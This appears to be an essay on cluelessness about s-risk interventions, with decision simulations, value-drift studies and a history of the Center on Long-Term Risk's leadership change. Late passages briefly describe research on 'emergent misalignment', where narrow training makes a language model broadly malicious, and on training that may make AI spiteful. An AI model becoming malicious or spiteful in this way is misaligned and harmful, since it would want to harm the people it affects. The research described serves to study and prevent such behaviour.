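*The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry in the cluelessness competition, studies the choices of simulated agents. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay, simulations and code. Dan, the software engineer who submitted the entry, chose its line of criticism from several the model proposed. Dan disclosed that the model wrote it, read the essay and code, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

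In the first model, an agent has 500 chances to act. At each step it can carry out one of ten interventions or do nothing, which is worth zero. About half the interventions are harmful. The agent doesn't know which, but each time it acts it gets a noisy measurement of that intervention's value. The essay compares three ways of choosing over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
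|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Has a single set of probabilities, and acts when an intervention looks better than nothing in a random draw from them | About 661 |
| Free picker | Has a range of probabilities, and picks at random among the options that no other option clearly beats | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same range, and acts only if an intervention is better than nothing across the whole range | 0 |

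The gap between the first two is noise. An agent that chose the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so both learned quickly. The defaulter never acted in any of the 300 runs because its beliefs were too vague to favour any intervention, and without acting it never got the measurements that would have made them more precise. The free picker began with eleven options it couldn't rank, including doing nothing, and narrowed them to one.

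The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions, one of which does as much good as the other does harm, and has no evidence about which is which. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess and tossing a coin both produced an average value of 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result had to be near zero because the simulation generates the guess independently of the truth. The model is the worked example with *q* set to 0.5.

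In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar area of work, where it produces 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new area is favourable and yields 2 units per step. Otherwise, the first visit does 50 units of harm and the agent returns to the familiar area. One visit reveals which kind of area it is.

Over 500 steps, staying put is worth 500. Exploring is worth 1,000 if the area is favourable. If it isn't, the agent loses 50 units on the first step and then gains 1 unit on each of the remaining 499, for a total of 449. Exploring breaks even when

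1,000*p* + 449(1 − *p*) = 500

which gives *p* = 51/551, or about 0.09. With only 10 steps, *p* would have to be about 0.84, because there is little time to make up for the harm.

Suppose the agent can say only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring is better at every value in that range, so even the maximality rule favours it. *The Learning Trap* concludes that we may be able to rank whole policies when we can't rank single actions, and that research and capacity building are plausibly among the policies that rank well.

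### DiGiovanni's replies

In the comments on *The Learning Trap*, DiGiovanni objected that the argument from unawareness doesn't imply that people should default to inaction, since it gives no impartial reason to favour doing nothing either.

This is a good answer to the first model as a criticism of DiGiovanni, but the defaulter is still a useful warning to some supporters of capacity building. A fund that spends nothing until a project is better than inaction under every distribution follows the same rule, and it will wait forever if only action would produce the missing evidence.

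DiGiovanni's second objection is that the third model requires researchers to become aware of all the considerations that determine whether an action is good or bad overall, which is much harder than becoming aware of some new ones. But someone with precise beliefs doesn't need to know them all. Suppose eleven equally important considerations each count for or against an intervention, and a researcher has discovered one, which counts in favour. If each of the other ten is equally likely to point either way, the probability that the intervention is good overall is 62 percent, so a single discovery is enough to do better than chance.

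But that result depends heavily on the assumption about the other ten. If the probability that each one favours the intervention could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance that the intervention is good could be anywhere from 37 to 83 percent, and the researcher can't tell whether the discovery has helped. DiGiovanni denies that we can treat undiscovered considerations as evenly balanced. So the dispute is more about whether anyone can justify assuming that balance than about how many considerations research must find.

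The last objection is that nobody knows how many steps there will be. In the third model, exploring beats staying put by *p*(*T* + 51) − 51 units, where *T* is the number of steps. Because this formula is linear in *T*, an agent that is merely unsure of *T* can use its average value. If 10 steps and 500 steps are equally likely, the average is 255, and exploring is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.17.

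The objection works if the average is imprecise. With *p* as low as 0.15, exploring is better only if the average is above 289 steps. An agent whose distributions put the average anywhere between 100 and 500 steps would have no preference. Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by more than a decade, so supporters of exploration can't simply assume a long horizon.

### Which model resembles s-risk research

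The second model is the closest for what matters most, because nobody will be able to observe how an intervention changed the amount of suffering after a lock-in event and then choose again. But the model is too pessimistic in assuming that the evidence is perfectly balanced. Researchers have arguments and analogies that may make their guesses more accurate, though they can't check by how much.

The first model fits some intermediate steps. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can test whether inoculation prompting makes a language model less malicious, and adjust the method if it doesn't. Such experiments can show whether an intervention achieves its immediate aim, but not whether achieving that aim reduces s-risks. Most of the uncertainty about whether the intervention helps or harms is about this second question.

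The third model partly reflects how researchers discover considerations, but it understates how harmful mistakes can be. Its agent suffers a limited harm once and then returns home. If entering a harmful area were instead irreversible and the agent lost 1 unit at every step, exploring would be worth 2*Tp* − *T*(1 − *p*). It would beat staying put only if *p* were above two thirds, however long the agent had. A lock-in event caused by a failed intervention would do this kind of lasting harm, but a wrong conclusion in a private study usually would not, at least until someone acts on it.

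So the third model supports research better than it supports early action. *The Learning Trap* nevertheless emphasises action and says that nobody discovered the important considerations "from an armchair". Tomasik's argument about near misses is a counterexample to that claim, since it came from reasoning and discussion rather than from building an AI that nearly worked.

Another commenter suggested getting artificial feedback by simulating the far future in detail, but noted that this might cause a great deal of suffering. Dan would rather rely on short- and medium-term predictions, which people can score and learn from. This would avoid the suffering, but researchers still wouldn't know how far into the future their forecasting skill extends.

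### When evidence makes beliefs vaguer

Even free and accurate information can make someone less able to choose. This can happen through dilation, where learning something widens the range of probabilities in a person's imprecise beliefs.

Suppose an envelope contains either a red card or a black one. You have no idea how the card was chosen, so your probability for red lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone has also tossed a fair coin and hidden the result, so your probability for heads is exactly 0.5. A friend who has seen both the card and the coin tells you truthfully whether they "match", which means either heads and red or tails and black.

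If *r* is the probability of a red card, the probability of a match is 0.5*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5. The probability of heads, once you hear that they match, is therefore

P(heads | match) = 0.5*r* / 0.5 = *r*

which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If your friend says they don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − *r*, which has the same range. You had a precise belief about the coin and you will lose it whatever your friend says.

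Suppose you can bet on heads, winning 10 units if you are right and losing 8 if you are wrong. Before your friend speaks, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 unit. After you hear "match", it is worth 18*r* − 8, which lies between −6.2 and +8.2, and "no match" leaves you with the same range. Under the maximality rule, you no longer have a reason to prefer betting. If you always decline in such cases, you lose a bet worth 1 unit by hearing your friend, so you should be willing to pay anything less than 1 unit to stop your friend from speaking.

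Good's theorem rules this out for people with precise beliefs. If you were sure that *r* was 0.7, the bet would be worth 4.6 after "match" and −2.6 after "no match", so you would bet only after "match". Since each answer is equally likely, listening would raise your expected gain from 1 to 2.3.

People with imprecise beliefs can avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to bet regardless of what they hear, which is worth 1 unit under every distribution. Deciding beforehand also worked for the group that could study a question before crunch time. So free evidence harms only people who have imprecise beliefs, reconsider after hearing it, and then choose the worse option when they have no preference.

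A person could also replace the range with a single number. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that someone who cares about accuracy may move from imprecise beliefs to precise ones without new evidence, because the imprecise beliefs already allowed every guess that the precise ones allow. They argue that the reverse move, which they call "dilating", is not permitted without new evidence. Choosing a number would make Good's theorem apply again, but the second simulation shows that it wouldn't improve an uninformed guess.

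The near-miss argument had a similar effect to dilation. It made the case for building concern for suffering into AI depend on the probability of a flipped goal, which nobody can estimate well. This wasn't strictly dilation, because Tomasik had thought of a new possibility, whereas you already knew what your friend might say about the coin. The original favourable judgement was also less secure than your belief about the coin. It left out a risk that was there all along, so losing confidence in it was an improvement, even if it made choosing harder.

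*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* mentions dilation but asks why learning should fail for impartial altruists when it works for most other people. Part of the answer is that most people can eventually make an observation that narrows their beliefs again, while s-risk researchers may never get one. For example, a doctor whose beliefs about a treatment become vaguer after one trial can run another.

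### What would count as evidence

In the *AMA*, DiGiovanni said that we are clueless mostly because we lack a good enough theory, and that enough information and modelling could in principle provide one. DiGiovanni also guessed that we are getting "slightly better" at predicting long-term outcomes, mainly because recent progress in AI gives us a better idea of what will shape the far future. But such a theory would have to cover an enormous number of interacting factors in fine detail. Sufficiently advanced AI might manage this, but it might not if some relevant facts are permanently out of reach, such as facts about parts of the universe that can't affect us.

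Dan asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would show we can know the long-term consequences of our actions. Dan would take bad short-term predictions as evidence for cluelessness, and complained that DiGiovanni seems unmoved by good ones. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because someone who can't predict next year's side effects is unlikely to predict those a million years from now, and even someone who can may fail at the harder task. But good predictions should count as some evidence against cluelessness, especially if they concern how interventions backfire and not just when events will happen.

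A useful test would be to ask CLR and other groups to predict the side effects of their projects before starting them, including who else will use the results and for what. If they did no better than chance even over two or three years, that would be strong evidence against research as a way of finding safe interventions. If they kept doing well as the predictions covered longer periods and stranger situations, DiGiovanni would have to explain why the skill should suddenly disappear.

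Separate teams could also judge the same interventions without seeing each other's work. With 50 interventions, they would disagree on about 25 if their research was no better than a coin toss, 21 if it was right 70 percent of the time, and 9 if it was right 90 percent of the time. Chance could easily account for the difference between 25 and 21, so the test would detect very reliable research but not modestly reliable research, which might still be worth funding. Agreement would also prove little if the teams had read the same books and shared blind spots.

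If Vinding is right, verdicts on specific interventions will change less often as more people study these questions, and few discoveries will count against research itself. His view would be less plausible if people looked just as hard for flaws in research and saving and found that verdicts on them reversed as often as verdicts on campaigns. DiGiovanni's view would be less plausible if someone compared two real options in detail and critics who tried for years to overturn the result could change only how much better one option looked, not which option looked better.

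## Whether people and organisations keep the aims they were built for

Any findings about which interventions reduce s-risks will help only if somebody still wants to use them, and the same is true of savings, trained people and institutions. That motivation could be lost through value drift, a change over time in the aims of a person or organisation. The psychological evidence that Vinding cites concerns something much broader than the wish to prevent astronomical suffering.

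### How stable adults' values are

Many psychologists measure people's values using Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten types. Two of these, benevolence (concern for people in one's own group) and universalism (concern for people outside it), make up "self-transcendence", the closest measure of altruism in these surveys.

The usual statistic is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two dates. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept the same place relative to everyone else, while 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. The correlation would still be 1 if everyone became less caring by the same amount, so researchers also look at average scores.

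Over short periods, values look fairly stable. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities "highly stable", except that women's attachment to tradition and security became less stable after 50. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 years old. The correlations between their earlier and later values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, which suggests their values were still settling.

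Longer studies give lower figures. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found an average correlation of only 0.44 between their values at the start and end. But the correlation was already 0.53 after one year, and people's values presumably don't change that much in a year, so much of the drop must come from people answering the same questionnaire a little differently each time. If that noise is constant, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes it and leaves a correlation of about 0.83 over the other eleven years. The same calculation for benevolence gives 0.79.

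Young people's values are less predictable. Among Millennials, the youngest generation in the Dutch sample, the correlation between benevolence scores taken 12 years apart was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for baby boomers. A Millennial's first score therefore accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the last one (0.25 squared). Millennials did come to value benevolence slightly more on average, but a programme that picks unusually caring young people can't assume that the same people will stand out a decade later.

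The participants most like s-risk recruits are probably the German peace activists and sympathisers whom Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* They had joined a long-running survey in 1985 as children and teenagers worried about nuclear war. The researchers compared the values of 242 of them every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The correlation for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, reached 0.69 in their early thirties and fell to 0.48 in their forties. The group's average score rose slightly, from 6.19 to 6.41 out of 8, while members' positions relative to one another changed.

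Nearly 1,500 people left an address in 1985, and those still answering decades later may be the steadier ones. The self-transcendence score is a bigger problem for applying the result to s-risks. It came from two items, helpfulness and protection of the environment, so someone could give up on disarmament entirely and keep the same score.

### How many effective altruists stay

Effective altruists have tried to measure whether people who once gave much of their money or working life to doing good still do so years later. The most discouraging figures are in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, which reports on 38 of its author's acquaintances after five years. Nine of the 16 who had been giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent, still were, as were eight of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth. Most of those the author talked to had been very confident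 that they would stay altruistic.

Ben Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared these figures with five other estimates and became more hopeful. One estimate covered 69 people who attended a 2014 retreat run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. By Todd's count, about ten had dropped out six years later, including only one of the 24 speakers. Todd guessed that people with strong commitment and many friends in the movement have a 10 percent chance of becoming less involved or leaving within five years, compared with 40 percent for people who have pledged part of their income but are otherwise little involved.

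Estimates of how many people stay involved in effective altruism depend heavily on the method. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* estimated that about 60 percent were still involved after four to five years, by comparing the number of people who took the survey in 2014 with the number of later respondents who had joined by then. Matching email addresses across surveys gave 16 percent, which is low partly because people change addresses. The records of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, implied 74 percent.

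All these figures are also old. Todd warned that many people might leave after a major scandal, and noted that the movement hadn't yet had one. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed two years later.

### Caring about suffering and working on s-risks

*Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* explicitly doesn't count a change of cause as drift, and neither does Todd. An s-risk researcher who leaves to raise money for malaria nets therefore wouldn't count as having drifted. That definition is sensible for measuring whether people remain altruistic, but a fund for reducing s-risks needs to know whether they will keep working on s-risks.

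To keep that narrower aim, a researcher has to go on caring about others and also go on believing several other things. These include that preventing suffering deserves special weight, that people today can influence the far future, that the risks being studied are the important ones, and that the available work does more good than harm. Suppose the researcher's altruism has a 95 percent chance of surviving five years and each of the four beliefs has a 90 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five survive is

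0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.62

A survey of values would detect only the 95 percent. The other losses would come from people reading, arguing and changing their minds, as s-risk organisations train people to do.

Narrow commitments aren't always fragile. In *Stability and change in New Zealanders' political party support*, Satherley, Osborne and Sibley found correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 over five years for support of particular parties, similar to the figures for broad values. But regular elections remind party supporters which side they are on, and their family and friends often vote the same way. Few of them chose a party expecting to leave it if they heard a good enough argument, whereas people who work on s-risks may expect to change their aims if persuaded by an argument about imprecise probabilities.

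### From a Swiss student group to CLR

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the best-documented case of people trying to keep this aim. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* traces its origins to a student group in Switzerland in 2011. Brian Tomasik did much of the early thinking. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he ran a Facebook poll in July 2013 to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, and the Foundational Research Institute began that month.

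The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which also coordinated the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries. The foundation handed that work to others in 2018, and the following year the group stopped everything except research on s-risks. It moved to London in late 2019 and took its present name in March 2020. CLR's aim therefore narrowed over most of its first decade, whereas people usually fear that a growing organisation's aims will broaden.

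The new name doesn't mention suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, so it emphasised suffering in its tagline and mission statement instead. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* for CLR lists the charity's first object as the advancement of education, primarily about emerging technologies such as AI. Neither the name nor that object would stop a later board from dropping s-risks, so CLR's commitment to its purpose depends mostly on its staff and funders.

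Work on s-risks has at times had very few funders. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) budgeted $1.83 million for 2021, enough for about 14 full-time staff. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), about $1.24 million came from one new grant-maker, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and CLR might have struggled to stay that size without it. A funding shortfall in late 2022 forced CLR to cut its budget for the next year by 30 percent, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. If a funder as large as the Center for Emerging Risk Research had lost interest in s-risks, CLR would have had to shrink or find a different purpose. CLR also had influence over the grant-maker, because CLR's staff advised it on what to fund.

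### Fellows, courses and grants

CLR's main way of training people is a summer fellowship of a few months, which it has run every year since 2020.

| Year | Fellows | What CLR has reported about them since |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9, from 67 applications | At least four hired by CLR, two given grants |
| 2021 | 14, in two cohorts | Three hired by CLR |
| 2022 | 9 | One hired by CLR, one at the Alignment Research Center, one in other alignment research |
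| 2023 | 10 | |
| 2025 | 4, from a record number of applications | One hired by CLR |

CLR hired at least nine of the 46 fellows from those five summers. That is impressive recruitment for a small organisation, but it is less informative about drift, because most of these outcomes date from within a year of each fellowship.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also ran two introductory seminars in early 2021 with about 15 participants each, and two introductory courses a year later with seven each. Participants rated them highly, but the ratings don't show whether people stayed interested in s-risks afterwards. In 2022, CLR staff also held calls or meetings with more than 150 interested people, and CLR thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community.

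The grant fund has the fullest record. Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, worth roughly $1.6 million in total. Nearly $700,000 of that paid for degree study. The managers didn't always expect recipients to adopt the narrow aim of reducing s-risks. When they gave Johannes Treutlein about $145,000 for a master's degree in computer science, they noted that Treutlein did not intend to focus mainly on s-risks, so later work on something else would not be drift.

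Former fellows of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have gone on to organisations including Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. In 2022 CLR said it had not systematically assessed how much difference it had made to these careers. Individual cases are also hard to assess. In 2018 the fund paid $27,450 to free the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo from a year of teaching. Kokotajlo joined CLR in 2020, became one of its lead researchers and left for OpenAI in 2022, but continued to mentor CLR's fellows.

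The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is younger and has also lost a leader. Vinding, one of its two founders, has kept defending s-risk capacity building since he left, so his aims don't seem to have drifted. But CRS isn't an independent second test, because Baumann, the other founder, sat on the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2021 and 2022 and has helped choose CLR's grant recipients since 2021.

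### The change of leadership in January 2025

Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's 2019 research agenda on AI conflict and became the organisation's sole executive director in 2023, stepped down in January 2025. Over the previous year or so, Clifton had become convinced that we are clueless about whether interventions against s-risks reduce or increase expected suffering, and found it plausible that the same is true of interventions meant to improve total welfare. Clifton had treated s-risk reduction as the most important work in the world for six years, and described giving up hope in it as a real loss.

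Clifton didn't leave altogether. The plan was to spend part of the week at CLR, mostly helping with the handover, and part at Polaris Ventures, a grant-maker, leading its grants for animal welfare and helping with those for AI. Polaris had not changed its own views on cluelessness. It was starting to make small animal welfare grants as a form of "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among causes that different moral and empirical outlooks would favour. Clifton thought animal welfare was more likely than s-risk work to be the right choice overall, but wasn't confident that cluelessness didn't undermine it too. (Bracketing is an attempt to show why it might not.)

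The other members of CLR's conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a view similar to Clifton's. The rest of the staff and the board did not share that view and still supported the existing priorities.

Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. Both had started at CLR as summer fellows, Cook in 2021 and Taylor in 2022. They accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of each s-risk makes it harder to find robust ways of reducing it, but they remained convinced that CLR should continue. Taylor took the job while considering other options and left in August. Niels Warncke then took over the empirical research. He had received £3,200 from the CLR Fund in 2024 for a project before becoming a fellow.

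The doubts had been growing for years, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had funded some of the work behind them. In 2021, CLR reported that some staff were studying how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, after long discussions about whether efforts to shape the far future might do great unintended harm. The CLR Fund gave about $83,000 for DiGiovanni's graduate studies in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 it gave Sylvester Kollin, a former fellow, £3,000 for research that included choice under unawareness, and the next year £39,180 for a master's degree in the philosophy of science. Kollin later wrote the paper on bracketing with Clifton and others.

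### What CLR has done since

Cook and Taylor published their first plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in February 2025. CLR would put most of its research effort into "capacity-building research", meaning experiments on language models that outsiders could easily understand and that would lead to collaboration with AI companies. It wanted to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year. A smaller programme called "strategic readiness" would study when interventions robustly reduce s-risks. In effect, CLR responded to doubts about its interventions by building more capacity.

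The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study the personas that language models acquire in training. It had contributed to the original paper on "emergent misalignment", where a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. It also began unpublished experiments on whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful elsewhere. Spite is relevant to s-risks because a spiteful AI would want others to suffer.

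In late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to recruit up to three more empirical researchers, a community coordinator, and one researcher to continue its strategic readiness work. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) described two research streams, one on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements in bargaining, and did not list strategic readiness as a separate stream. The strategic readiness researchers may have been working within the other two, since most of their earlier work had supported those agendas. But strategic readiness research was meant to find out whether the other programmes do more good than harm, so it would be worrying if it had shrunk while they grew.

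### Correction, loss or endurance

This story can be seen as a success for research. An organisation paid people to think about how to reduce s-risks, several of them found a serious objection to its work, and its director acted on the objection at some personal sacrifice. The case for research depends on people being willing to act on what they learn, and the research would have had little point if everyone at CLR had been certain to carry on regardless of the findings.

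But Clifton's departure was a correction only if the argument for cluelessness is sound, which is still disputed. We can't settle that by counting how many people at CLR take each side. The four who changed their minds had probably thought about the question more than their colleagues had, but they had also discussed it with one another for years, so their judgements are not independent. On the other side, people whose jobs depend on a mission have a reason to keep believing in it.

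A donor who gave money in 2019 to build expertise on s-risks could see the results as a loss, although most of it looks like waste rather than misuse. Six years of experience in AI conflict moved partly into animal welfare grants, a scholarship helped train the best-known critic of the enterprise, and one of the two new leaders left within eight months.

Whether the investment was wasted depends on what the donor wanted. Clifton seems to have cared about suffering throughout and to have changed only a belief about which work would reduce it. If the donor cared about suffering in general and would have been persuaded by the same arguments, Clifton did what the donor would have done, but if the donor found the arguments weak, Clifton took the investment elsewhere. In either case, this change would not have shown up in the Dutch survey or Todd's drop-out figures.

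The third reading is that CLR proved durable, which is hard to deny on the bare facts. It lost its director, and its conceptual researchers no longer shared its confidence, yet it found successors among its former fellows, kept the fellowship running and published research that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up. But some of this durability may come from selection. If people who come to doubt the work tend to leave, those who remain will be more confident on average, even if nobody has found a good answer to the doubts. An organisation could keep its aim for decades this way while getting worse at noticing whether the aim is mistaken. CLR has some protection against this, since DiGiovanni stayed and kept publishing the case against the work.

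The emphasis on work that outsiders value could also slowly change CLR's aim without anyone deciding to. Research on malicious personas is useful even to AI companies unaware of s-risks. If CLR hires people for their skill in such research and measures success by its reputation among AI safety researchers, it could become an ordinary alignment group within a few years. There is no sign yet that this has happened.

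The second and third readings show a conflict within the case for capacity building. Research is useful when people are willing to abandon a plan, but a fund or an institution keeps its value when people stick to its purpose. CLR needed both kinds of people in 2025 and happened to have them. A smaller group, or one whose board agreed with Clifton, might have closed.

One organisation of about a dozen people is too small a sample to estimate how often any of this happens. But it shows that training people to reduce s-risks can lead some of them to conclude that they don't know how, and that an organisation can continue after its own director reaches that conclusion. To estimate a rate, CLR could start by asking the 23 fellows of 2020 and 2021, who finished at least five years ago, whether they still think s-risks should be a priority and, if not, whether they stopped caring about the problem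 or stopped believing that anyone knows how to help.
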